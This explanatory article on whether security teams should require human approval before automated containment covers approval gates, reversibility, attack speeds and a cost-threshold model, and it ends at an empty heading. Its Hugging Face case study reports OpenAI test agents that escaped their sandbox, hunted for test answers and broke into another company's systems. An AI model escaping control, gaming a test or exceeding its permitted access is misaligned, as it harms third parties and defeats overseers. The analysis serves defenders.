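# Human approval of automated containment in cyber defense

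## What is automated containment, and what does it mean for a person to approve it?

In computer security, containment means keeping an attack from spreading once it has begun. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as preventing the expansion of an incident. In practice, this means cutting a machine off the network, blocking traffic to an address, disabling an account or locking a suspicious file away. This work usually falls to a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them.

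Containment is automated when software carries out the action, whether or not a person approves it first. NIST suggests that organizations consider automating some containment actions, and recommends that staff still be able to choose actions manually "instead of or in addition to" the automated ones. That leaves each organization to decide which actions run without approval and which need it.

### One alert on one laptop

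Suppose Mimikatz starts running on an employee's laptop. Mimikatz is a free tool that pulls passwords, or scrambled forms of them, out of a computer's memory. MITRE ATT&CK's *OS Credential Dumping* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, explains that an intruder can use what the tool finds to log in to other machines. Microsoft points out that the Windows process that handles logins may hold a domain administrator's credentials as well as the current user's, and a domain administrator controls the computers across a company's Windows network.

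The first alert comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on each computer, records activity and can carry out containment. The security company LimaCharlie built its tutorial *Human-in-the-Loop Response Automation* around this same alert. The tutorial's detection rule is deliberately crude. It fires when a program starts whose file name ends in mimikatz.exe or one of two other names, one of which belongs to ProcDump, a diagnostic tool that Microsoft publishes. A production rule would also check more than the name, such as whether the program tries to access the memory of the login process.

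Even a better rule can produce a false positive, meaning an alarm, or an action taken on it, against something harmless. According to LimaCharlie, this could happen when a system administrator runs a legitimate tool, or when a "red team", people the company hired to attack it as a test, is at work. In both cases the software has correctly identified the tool, but the company is not under a real attack.

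Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software gathers context for the alert by running playbooks across many security tools. A playbook is a written or programmed sequence of steps for handling one kind of alert. In the example playbook from Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows*, the software opens a case file, searches the logs for records of the suspect machine and passes them to an AI model. The model classifies the case as "confirmed compromise", "likely benign" or "needs review", and gives reasons. None of these steps changes anything on the machine, so a person has little to approve.

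The playbook next proposes host isolation, which cuts the computer off the network except for the link to its security console. Microsoft's *Explain device actions* describes a version that can leave Outlook and Teams running, so the employee can still ask what has happened.

In LimaCharlie's setup, the playbook now stops at an approval gate, a point where a playbook or agent waits until a person approves or refuses the next action. A message in the SOC's chat channel gives the names of the laptop and the program, with two buttons. If an analyst presses "approve", the software isolates the laptop. If the analyst presses "deny", the laptop stays connected and carries a monitoring tag for 24 hours. If nobody responds within ten minutes, the software treats the request as denied. The approval delay, the time between the request and the person's decision, is therefore at most ten minutes, but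 a request that nobody answers has the same effect on the laptop as one that an analyst investigated and denied.

An analyst can approve containment in a second, but two names in a chat message aren't enough to tell whether the person at the keyboard is an intruder, an administrator or a hired tester. To find out, the analyst has to read the logs, check whether a test is under way or call the laptop's owner. The value of the approval depends largely on what the analyst learns before giving it.

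### What each response stops and what it can break

Isolation is one of several responses to an alert, and some do much more harm than others when used by mistake. The table compares five of these responses. Blast radius is the number of systems and people that one action can disrupt.

| Response | What it stops | What it breaks if the alarm was wrong | How easily staff can undo it | Blast radius |
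|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a host | The intruder's control of the machine, theft of data from it, movement to other machines | The user's work on the network; on a server, the service it provides | Usually one command from the console; harder if the machine has lost its link to the console | One user for a laptop, possibly a whole company for a server |
| Block an address | Traffic to or from a machine that the attacker uses | Access for harmless sites or users behind the same address | Easy: remove the block or let it expire | From one machine to thousands of sites or users |
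| Disable an account | Use of a stolen login for mail, files and other machines | The employee's access to everything behind that login | Easy: enable the account again | One person, or every program that runs under a shared account |
| Quarantine a file | Malware that has not yet run, or would run again | The program that needs the file; for a system file, perhaps the whole machine | Usually easy: restore the file, provided the machine still works | One program on one machine, or the same program on every machine |
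| Install a patch | Future use of a known flaw; it does not remove an intruder who is already inside | Software that does not work with the new version | Hardest: staff need a tested way back to the old version | Every machine that receives the patch |

Blocking one internet address can cut off many users or websites. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that internet providers now put hundreds or even thousands of customers behind a single address. Websites share addresses too. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many sites, recounts how an Austrian court ordered providers to block 11 of its addresses to stop 14 websites. The block made thousands of other sites unreachable in Austria for two days. An automated playbook that blocked the same addresses would do the same damage.

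Undoing an action can also be harder than a product's manual suggests. An analyst normally releases an isolated laptop with a click in Microsoft's console, but sometimes the laptop has lost its link to the console and the click does nothing. *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, a guide from Red Canary, which monitors security for other companies, describes what to do then. The analyst downloads a script made for that particular laptop, transfers it there and runs it as an administrator, which is awkward when the laptop's owner works from home.

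Some companies run a script that regularly makes sure all active employees have working accounts, and Microsoft warns that such a script may re-enable a disabled account in the middle of an attack. Microsoft also offers a milder action, "contain user", which stops a suspect account from reaching protected machines without disabling the account.

NIST lists patching under recovery, the work of restoring systems after an attack, so it is not strictly containment. Patching is in the table because organizations face the same choice of whether to let the software act or wait for a person to approve.

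*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) ranks containment actions by how much autonomy software can have in taking them, and treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Under this ranking, software may block an address without approval if the block expires by itself. It may isolate a production machine, one that the business depends on, if the organization has a tested, automatic way to restore the connection. Otherwise, a person should approve each case. Ghanem argues for the ranking but ran no experiment to support it. Unlike a plain list of "safe" and "dangerous" actions, though, it recognizes that the same isolation command can be acceptable in one company and reckless in another, depending on how well each can reverse it.

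### Four arrangements for the same laptop

Return to the laptop, with the alert enriched and isolation proposed. An organization can give people four different parts in what follows.

The company can require approval before the action. The laptop then stays online until an analyst agrees, as in LimaCharlie's tutorial. If the analyst is slow to answer, the intruder has more time.

A system can let the action go ahead unless a person vetoes it in time. The analyst gets the same message and the same ten minutes, but now the machine is isolated if the analyst doesn't reply. The difference can be a single setting, the answer that the software records when nobody replies. LimaCharlie suggests a similar design as an extension, in which an unanswered request goes to managers with a shorter deadline, and the playbook isolates the machine if that deadline passes too.

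The third possibility is contain-then-review, in which the software acts at once and a person decides afterwards whether to undo the action. Microsoft added automatic isolation to its Defender product in May 2026, as a preview for employees' workstations. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, the isolation lifts after a set period, or earlier if an operator releases the machine. Microsoft has published the timeline of one case, at the direct-selling company QNET. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20, the software selected isolation at 09:25:02, and the machine was offline at 09:25:28, before an analyst picked up the case. Most of those 128 seconds went into correlating the alerts. This is a vendor's showcase, so it shows that the sequence works but not how often the software isolates a machine that nobody had attacked.

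Finally, the organization can rely on pre-authorization, which is permission given in advance for a class of actions, without review of individual cases. For example, every laptop that raises this alert goes offline and comes back when some fixed condition is met. Under the "full automation" setting in Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, the software handles malicious files by itself and records each action in a history list. Staff can read the list and undo an action, but they don't have to.

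Contain-then-review also needs permission in advance, since somebody had to switch the feature on, but unlike the last arrangement it requires an analyst to look at this laptop afterwards. Ghanem describes such advance permission as moving the human decision "upstream", where an accountable person defines which actions the software may take at speed and within what bounds, and staff audit the results later. A person approves something in all four arrangements, but the approval ranges from one laptop on one afternoon in the first to every laptop that will ever raise the alert in the fourth, where the person who gave it may have left the company before the software acts.

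Product labels do not always make clear which arrangement is in force. Microsoft's "semi-automation" levels require a person's approval before the software removes some or all suspicious files. But Microsoft explains that automatic attack disruption, the feature that isolated the machine at QNET, still acts without manual approval under these settings, so "semi" does not mean that a person approves every isolation.

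### In, on and out of the loop

People in cyber defense often describe the human's role with three phrases that are also common in the debate about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines them for weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and use force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and one with the human out of the loop acts without any human input.

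Ghanem applies these phrases to security. "In the loop" means that a person approves each action before it happens. "On the loop" means that the software acts within bounds set in advance, while a person can veto or halt it in real time and checks a sample of its actions afterwards. "Out of the loop" means that people learn about the action later or never. By these definitions, pre-authorization without review is out of the loop.

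Contain-then-review doesn't fit these terms well. The analyst can release the laptop, which looks like an override, but at QNET the software had finished before any analyst took part, which looks like out of the loop. The fairer description depends on whether anybody was watching at the time. The same is true of the veto arrangement when the SOC is empty at three in the morning. Human Rights Watch saw this problem with weapons and counted a system as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the operator was only nominally on the loop. Because the terms are ambiguous, when a product is advertised as having human oversight, it is safer to ask what happens to the laptop if nobody answers and whether anyone has to look at it afterwards.

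### A wrong action and a late one

These arrangements are necessary to balance the risk that a wrong action disrupts legitimate work against the risk that a late one lets the attack spread.

The Australian government's guide to these tools, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), warns that badly configured SOAR software may make the first error by mistaking normal behavior for an incident, isolating the systems involved and interrupting the services that depend on them. False alarms are common. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) puts the share of SOC alerts that turn out to be false as high as 80 percent in one passage and 90 percent in another, which suggests that the exact number is unreliable. Those figures cover all alerts, though, and a sensible organization isolates machines for only some of them. Microsoft measures the precision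 of its own automatic containment at 99 percent or higher. If that is correct, at most one containment in a hundred hits something harmless. Precision doesn't measure how many attacks the software misses or how much damage a mistaken containment does.

As for the second error, NIST warns that an attacker deliberately left active for observation may gain further access or compromise other systems. The same opportunity arises by accident when an approval request sits unanswered in a chat channel. If Mimikatz finds an administrator's password in the laptop's memory and the intruder uses it before the analyst replies, isolating the laptop no longer contains the attack. The SOC then has to find any other machines the intruder reached and may have to disable the administrator's account, which disrupts more people than isolating the laptop would have.

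A machine's importance can be a reason both to hesitate before isolating it and to act quickly. An analyst might isolate an accountant's laptop on thin evidence, since the accountant would lose only an afternoon of work if the analyst were wrong, but hesitate over the server that takes the company's orders. Yet an intruder on that server can do far more harm in ten minutes than one on the laptop.

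## How fast do attacks move, and what has waiting for a person cost?

The harm from a ten-minute wait on the laptop running Mimikatz depends on how soon the intruder moves to another machine. The usual measure is breakout time, counted from the compromise of the first machine to that move. The *2026 Global Threat Report* from the security company CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as a 65 percent increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

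Breakout time is measured from when the intruder gets in, not from the first alert, so an analyst who answers within ten minutes can still be too late. If the EDR software takes 20 minutes to detect the intrusion, the analyst has nine minutes left before the average breakout. Intruders can also steal data without breaking out first. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) mentions an intrusion from the same report in which data theft began within four minutes of the break-in.

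An organization choosing an approval deadline would want to know what share of intruders break out in under ten minutes, which an average doesn't show. A few slow intrusions can pull the average well above the typical case. The figure also covers only "eCrime", meaning break-ins for money, and excludes intruders whom defenders stopped on the first machine, before they broke out.

The 27-second case is a poor argument for automated containment, although vendors like to quote it. Microsoft's software took 128 seconds at QNET, counted from the first alert, so it would also have been too late. Against an intruder that fast, a company has to rely on defenses already in place, such as keeping administrators' passwords off ordinary laptops.

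### Twenty-two seconds, or seventy minutes

Some criminal groups specialize in breaking into networks and then pass their access to a second group, which may install ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files for money. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

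The 22-second figure measures how quickly the first group hands over access, not how soon the ransomware group starts work. The first group now often installs the second group's malware as part of the original infection, so the second group has access almost at once and uses it when it likes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 case in which the second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the first infection. It later destroyed the victim's backups and deployed ransomware. Hand-offs of any kind appeared in only 9 percent of Mandiant's investigations that year, up from 4 percent in 2022.

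Seventy minutes is enough for a person to approve isolating one machine, if someone treats the first alert as urgent. Often nobody does, because the first infection looks like the routine malware that a SOC sees every day. Mandiant therefore advises companies to give routine malware alerts high priority and to clean up the infection before the second group begins its hands-on attack. This is sensible, but it requires the same analysts to make quick decisions on many more alerts.

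For many intrusions, the approval delay hardly matters because they are detected so late. Mandiant's median dwell time, the time from break-in to detection, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. Help Net Security gives a median of about nine days when victims found the intruder themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them. For espionage, and for North Koreans who get hired as IT workers under false identities, the median was 122 days. In 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the attack from the attackers. Approving containment faster, or not requiring approval at all, would not have helped those victims unless an earlier alert had been ignored.

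### Who collects the numbers

Most of these figures come from companies that sell faster response. CrowdStrike sells software that can isolate machines, and Google sells security software and the services of Mandiant's investigators. SANS, a security training organization, cautions that the statistics in such threat reports are specific to each organization's view.

Mandiant's and CrowdStrike's figures can be biased even if both companies report them honestly. Mandiant drew its figures from more than 500,000 hours of its own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. A company whose analyst isolated the laptop in five minutes, before anything else happened, has little reason to hire outside investigators, so the sample probably contains too many slow responses. CrowdStrike's figures cover the intrusions that its own products and staff observe. Year-to-year changes in one company's figures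 are more reliable than the level in any single year, though the customers and the attackers change too. Neither company's headline figures compare similar attacks with and without automated containment, and an organization would need that comparison to decide whether to remove an approval gate.

### Where the defender's time goes

An alert usually waits in a queue before anyone reads it. An analyst then investigates and may have to find someone with the authority to approve containment. If the alert arrives at night or on a weekend, all of this may wait until someone is at work.

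Prophet Security's *The Hugging Face Breach* estimates that an analyst can fully investigate 20 to 30 alerts in a shift, or roughly 16 to 24 minutes per alert over eight hours. An analyst who opened the Mimikatz alert immediately and investigated it fully would therefore use most of CrowdStrike's 29-minute breakout time. If five other alerts came first, the Mimikatz alert would wait another 80 to 120 minutes. Prophet Security sells AI that investigates alerts, so it has a reason to make analysts look slow. But even if analysts worked twice as fast, the five alerts would take 40 to 60 minutes.

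SOCs deal with this by sorting the queue so that an analyst sees the worst alerts first. The approval delay then depends heavily on whether the software or person sorting the alerts recognized the alert as serious.

The time spent finding someone with the authority to approve containment is harder to measure. An analyst may be allowed to isolate a laptop but not the server that takes customer orders, and the manager who can make that decision may be asleep. Neither CrowdStrike's breakout time nor Mandiant's dwell time measures this delay separately.

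Unstaffed hours can delay a response more than all other causes combined. Suppose a company staffs its SOC from nine to five on weekdays and has nobody on call. An alert that arrives at six on a Friday evening waits 63 hours. Phoning someone at home would shorten the response far more than cutting the investigation from 20 minutes to two.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, is an unusually well-documented case of a weekend delay. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. They had escaped their test environment and were looking for the test answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might hold.

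OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the break-in to Saturday, July 11. The agents uploaded a dataset built to make one of Hugging Face's processing machines run their commands. That evening they had control of more machines. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. They eventually ran code on 41 of the processing machines and also downloaded four private code repositories.

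Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted at length in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, with the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13. Not all of these were chances for Hugging Face to catch the intruder, because 4,914 of them took place on other companies' systems before the agents had touched Hugging Face, according to *The agent was cheating on a test*, an account of the timeline by the security vendor Anzenna.

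Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company uses a language model to triage its security alerts, separating real signals from daily noise. During the attack, the system connected several signals that were each ambiguous alone and flagged a compromise. But it did not raise the alert's severity, so nobody on call was paged, according to two vendors, Anzenna and Cyera (*Agentic attacks are no longer hypothetical*). Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

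Nobody outside Hugging Face can work out exactly how long the missed page delayed the response because, as Anzenna notes, the company does not give the time of the alert. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The agents' last recorded action was on July 13, which would put the detection on about July 11, the day of the break-in. These dates fit a software alert on Saturday and a staff response on Monday, but "detecting" could also mean the moment when a person first understood the alert. In that case, the delay before that moment would be in addition to the two days.

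People, not software, seem to have carried out the containment. Hugging Face credits AI with detecting the intrusion and later analyzing the logs. It lists closing the vulnerable paths, removing the agents from its clusters and revoking stolen credentials among the containment steps the company took, and it thanks teams who "responded around the clock". It does not say who gave the order or mention any automatic isolation. OpenAI had no part in the decision. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at SANS and a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, writes that Hugging Face contained the intrusion before OpenAI made contact.

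No approval request reached anyone, so no analyst was slow to answer one. An approval gate attached to the same alert would have failed in the same way, unless it was set to act when nobody answered.

A person could probably have helped on Saturday, though. The agents were relentless but not especially fast compared with the criminals CrowdStrike describes, and a responder paged at the start might have had hours before the agents controlled whole clusters. Some steps were too fast for anyone to interrupt. According to Anzenna, the agents became administrators of two clusters within a second of getting one badly protected credential. Someone would have had to act before the agents found that credential to prevent this.

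Automatically isolating the first machine might not have stopped the agents. They kept returning to old leads and switched to new channels when one closed, and another poisoned dataset could have given them another machine. Shutting down the whole dataset service would have been more effective, but it would have disrupted everyone who relied on it. A company would want to be fairly sure of an alert before letting software shut down the service, but Lee describes the agents' early probes as low-confidence signals that individually fell below the threshold for escalation.

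### What the delay cost

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, the company reports that the agents reached no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with the test. Even so, Lee writes, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because responders could not tell scattered pieces of test code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence.

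A criminal could have done far more damage over the same weekend. Anzenna reports that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud service was set to run as a trial that would change nothing. Hugging Face says this was because the agents' goal rewarded reach and information, not disruption. A ransomware group with the same access would have had a strong incentive to encrypt or delete what it found.

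Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that the company had caught the attack before the people who started it joined in, and that this had made the fight easier to win. OpenAI announced the next day that its own test was responsible. No criminals had been waiting to take over, so the incident supports the argument for speed less than Delangue thought.

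The investigation also lost time when Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial AI models. The logs were full of real attack commands, so the models' safety filters blocked the requests. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. During an attack, safety filters could also block a playbook that relies on a language model to gather evidence for the approver.

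### When people looked and let it run

On Saturday, June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many machines to see which network connections they accept. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found that the agents were using an internal server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

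The mistake is understandable because a hacking test, like a red team exercise, is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking. That explanation was true but incomplete, and it made an alert about something dangerous look like a false positive. People responded with more context than any detection rule had, but they misjudged the alert, so the approval delay was not the problem here.

The agents continued until the server went down late on July 4. Responders took it offline the next day after discovering that the agents had administrator control of it. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, after making some repairs, and by July 8 the agents had found another way to the public internet. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

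Its staff moved much faster once they believed something was wrong. After another alert on July 19, responders spent the first hours of July 20 shutting down six workloads the agents had created, deleting 22 administrator accounts and disabling 311 storage areas the agents had used to exchange messages. By then the break-in at Hugging Face had been over for a week.

A pre-authorized rule could have paused the test on June 27 without waiting for someone to judge whether the port sweep was serious. It would sometimes have paused harmless tests, but automation still looks like a good fit here, because a research team would lose some hours, whereas a business loses sales when its order server is isolated. The rule might not have protected Hugging Face, since the agents got out in July through a different flaw from the one they had used in June, and OpenAI might have restarted the tests after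 a pause in June, as it did on July 7.

The same difficulty affects any argument from a single incident. Nobody can rerun that weekend with a working page, or with software that isolates the first machine, and compare the damage. Public incidents are also unrepresentative. Nobody writes a post-mortem when an analyst takes ten minutes to approve an isolation and nothing bad happens in the meantime. A company whose software wrongly cuts off a few laptops may not publish one either. The Hugging Face and OpenAI cases show two ways in which relying on people can fail, but not how often either happens or how often automation would have done better.

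### Attackers that work through the night

AI may make long delays more harmful even where it doesn't shorten the time to first breakout. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) cites an intrusion investigated by Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, in which an attacker using AI finished in under ten hours what would have taken people an estimated two weeks. No human team was timed on the same job, but if the estimate is even roughly right, a SOC that closes on Friday evening can no longer count on finding an intruder at an early stage on Monday.

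OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately use groups of AI agents like its own, which broke into Hugging Face. It calls such attacks a credible near-term threat to companies and predicts that they will be more sophisticated than that break-in. This forecast comes from a company that sells AI models and urges defenders to use more AI. The model that primarily drove the break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so criminals could not have rented it.

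The weekend at Hugging Face can't show how long a SOC has to approve containment against such agents, because the alert paged nobody. To find out, testers would have to run the agents against a defended network and time both the attack and the response from the first alert.

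## When is it worth waiting for a person?

Waiting for approval is worthwhile when the mistakes a person would prevent would do more damage than an attacker would do in the meantime. A short calculation can compare the two using p, the probability that the alarm is real; F, the loss from containing something harmless; and L(t), the extra loss if a real attack runs for time t before containment.

Assume at first that the reviewer is perfect, so the answer takes time t and is always right. If the software acts without asking, the company loses F whenever the alarm is false, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If the software waits, the reviewer spares everything harmless, but a real attack runs for time t, and the expected cost is p × L(t). Containing a real attack disrupts work too, but the company bears that cost either way, so it cancels out. Acting at once is therefore cheaper when

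p > F / (F + L(t))

The same threshold applies to other security decisions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses it to decide whether an analyst should escalate an alert or close it. If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. A 50 percent threshold is right only if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

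### A laptop and a server

The dollar figures from here on are illustrative. Suppose an accountant's laptop is isolated by mistake and stays offline for five hours. At $60 an hour for lost work, F is $300. Suppose also that an investigation takes 20 minutes, and that a real attack does an extra $6,000 of damage on average in that time. The threshold is 300/6,300, or just under 5 percent. The company should isolate the laptop at once even if 19 of every 20 such alarms are false.

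For the server that receives customers' orders, an outage costs $15,000 an hour and lasts six hours, so F is $90,000. A real attack does $30,000 of damage in 20 minutes. The threshold is 90,000/120,000, or 75 percent. The attack costs five times as much as the one on the laptop, but a mistaken isolation costs 300 times as much, so the software needs much better evidence before it acts alone.

The threshold also depends on how quickly someone answers. If an analyst could check the laptop within a minute, and an attacker could do only $300 of damage in that time, its threshold would rise to 50 percent. If nobody would read the server's alarm until Monday, and an attacker could do $2 million of damage before then, the server's threshold would fall to about 4 percent. So a company can sensibly require approval to isolate the server on a Tuesday afternoon but let the software isolate it on a Friday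 night.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers miss some attacks, approve some false alarms and cost money. Let m be the share of real attacks that the reviewer wrongly dismisses, and M the loss from a dismissed attack, which runs until something else reveals it. Let a be the share of false alarms that the reviewer approves, and c the cost of one review. Waiting now costs

p × [(1 − m) × L(t) + m × M] + (1 − p) × a × F + c

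and acting at once is cheaper when

p > [(1 − a) × F − c] / [(1 − a) × F + (1 − m) × L(t) + m × M]

Each of the three flaws makes the review less valuable and so lowers the threshold. Suppose the reviewer dismisses 10 percent of real attacks, approves 10 percent of false alarms and costs $20 per alert. A dismissed attack costs $60,000 if it started on the laptop and $300,000 if it started on the server. The laptop's threshold falls from 4.8 percent to 2.1 percent, and the server's from 75 percent to 59 percent. Most of the change comes from the dismissed attacks. The 10 percent rates are guesses, and using the measured accuracy of real reviewers could change both thresholds substantially.

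Asking for a review is never worth it if the review costs more than the mistakes it prevents. For example, it makes no sense to spend $20 of an analyst's time to avoid wrongly quarantining a file that costs $10 to restore.

When p is low enough, the cheapest option is to ignore the alarm, which costs p × M. With the numbers above, the cutoff is about 0.1 percent for the laptop and 3.6 percent for the server. The server's cutoff is higher because a reviewer who approves one false alarm in ten causes many expensive outages. Using the same error rate for both is crude, since an analyst would probably want more evidence before approving containment of the server.

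*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a similar reviewer, who recognizes 90 percent of attacks. When this reviewer checks every alert instead of 12 percent of them, the probability that a false alarm leads to action falls from 0.126 to 0.007. But the share of attacks the system catches also falls, from 97.1 percent to 88.5 percent, because the reviewer dismisses some real attacks along with the false alarms. The lower catch rate follows from the assumed 90 percent and was not measured in a SOC, but it shows that adding a person to an accurate detector can make the system miss more attacks.

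Software can review alerts faster and more cheaply than a person can. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a language-model system that took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert. Of the alerts it dismissed, 99.3 percent were harmless. An attacker can do little in 12.7 seconds, so the mistakes matter more than the delay. If the other 0.7 percent were attacks that cost $60,000 each, the average loss would be $420 per dismissed alert, thousands of times the price of the review. Attacks made up 18 percent of the alerts in one of the test sets, and the average loss would be smaller where attacks are rarer.

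### Containing first and checking afterwards

Under contain-then-review, a false alarm costs only the outage until someone releases the machine. If the analyst releases the laptop after 20 minutes, the cost of a false alarm (F) falls from $300 to $20, and the threshold falls from 5 percent to 0.3 percent. A 20-minute outage of the server costs $5,000, which lowers its threshold from 75 percent to 14 percent.

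The server's figure assumes that the server works again as soon as the analyst releases it. If staff need another hour to restart the software and sort out half-finished orders, a false alarm costs $20,000 and the threshold is 40 percent. If the action can't be undone, the review saves nothing and the threshold stays at 75 percent. Contain-then-review is therefore most valuable for actions that staff can reverse quickly and completely.

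A slow analyst now prolongs the outage after a false alarm instead of giving a real attacker more time. If both kinds of loss grew steadily, the delay would cancel out of the formula, leaving only the two hourly rates. An isolated laptop costs about the same every hour, but an attack can become far more expensive within a minute if the intruder finds an administrator's password. A company that particularly fears a very large loss therefore has another reason to act first.

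### Why most alarms are false

Using any of these thresholds requires an estimate of p, which is often much lower than a detector's advertised accuracy suggests. Suppose a company's software examines a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. The detector catches 99 percent of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It therefore raises about 10 real alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, so only about 1 percent of the alarms are real.

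When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. This is the base-rate problem. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a small network that has a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to limit false alarms to about one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70 percent, 58 percent of alarms would be real at the same false-alarm rate. Better detection hardly helps because the share of real alarms depends mostly on the false-alarm rate.

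Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of detectors. Several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close to meeting it. He acknowledges that his probabilities are assumptions. He worried that a security officer would learn to ignore a system that was usually wrong. Software with permission to isolate machines would act on the alarms, so the company would have a thousand mistaken isolations a day.

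At 1 percent, the alarms in the example fall below the threshold of about 5 percent for isolating a laptop without approval. They pass the 0.3 percent threshold for contain-then-review, but that threshold assumes each laptop is offline for only 20 minutes. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 1,000 false alarms would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 analysts on eight-hour shifts. With too few analysts, laptops would stay offline much longer, F would rise back toward $300, and the threshold would rise toward 5 percent. The formula applies to one alarm at a time, so a company has to check separately whether its staff can handle all of them.

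Suppose a second detector, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, also catches 99 percent of attacks and raises false alarms on 1 percent of harmless events. If the software acts only when both agree, about 10 real alarms and 10 false ones remain each day, so p is about 50 percent. That is high enough to justify isolating the laptop at once, which costs $150 on average, compared with $3,000 for waiting. It is still better to wait for a person before isolating the server, because isolating it at once costs $45,000 on average and waiting costs $15,000. The total also drops to about 20 alarms a day, which one analyst can investigate in a shift.

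Independence between detectors is hard to get. An administrator who runs a password tool for a good reason may trigger both a rule that matches the tool's name and one that monitors the login process's memory. If the second detector fires on 20 percent of the first one's false alarms instead of 1 percent, p is only 4.7 percent, just below the laptop's threshold. A useful second signal should depend on something the harmless explanation would not produce, such as a login from an unfamiliar country.

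More evidence can also take time to arrive. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models the use of decoy systems to catch malicious insiders, and compares raising an alarm after two suspicious visits with waiting for a third. Waiting had the lower cost in 22 of 27 comparisons. The five exceptions all used the same pair of cost settings, in which the cost of damage from an attack was high relative to that of a false detection.

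Software can also add up many weak signals about the same person or machine. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this on a simulated network modeled on Google's. Rules that checked one event at a time found 73 percent of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A method that added up the signals, and gave less weight to rules that fire often, found 63 percent with only 11 false alarms a day. The simulated logs were unusually complete, so results on a real network would probably be worse.

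Canale also had a language model review the alerts. The model removed 90 percent of the false alarms it saw, but it also dismissed 31 to 44 percent of the attacks. It dismissed fewer attacks when a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and left the model only the rest. In three simulations of this setup, it dismissed none of the 25 attacks it had to judge, and in three more it dismissed four attacks.

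### Research on the cost of responding

Researchers have applied this kind of cost comparison to intrusion response for more than two decades. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) gave each type of attack a damage cost and a response cost, in relative units, and proposed that software respond only if the damage cost was higher. An outsider taking full control of a machine had a damage cost of 100 and a response cost of 60, so the software would respond. A simple network scan had a damage cost of 2 and a response cost of 5, so the software would only record it.

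They tested the rule on data from a 1998 evaluation run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which testers inserted attacks into simulated military network traffic. The total cost was 38,256 units with no response at all, between 27,105 and 28,255 with a response to every detected attack, depending on the detector, and between 24,646 and 25,776 with a response only when the rule allowed it. Most of the saving came from responding at all, and not responding to low-cost attacks cut the remaining cost by about 9 percent.

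The experiment provides little evidence about uncertain alarms. The detectors misclassified fewer than 0.2 percent of connections, and the rule for responding leaves out what this report calls p, comparing damage with response cost as if the detection were certain.

Lee and colleagues also treat a laptop and a server alike. They multiply both the damage cost and the response cost by the importance of the machine, so importance cancels out and only the type of attack affects the decision. In the illustrative cases, F is 300 times higher for the server but L is only five times higher, so the software should isolate one and ask about the other. Each company has to find out for itself whether its costs rise in proportion, as Lee and colleagues assume, or at different rates, as in the illustrative cases.

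### When to stop waiting

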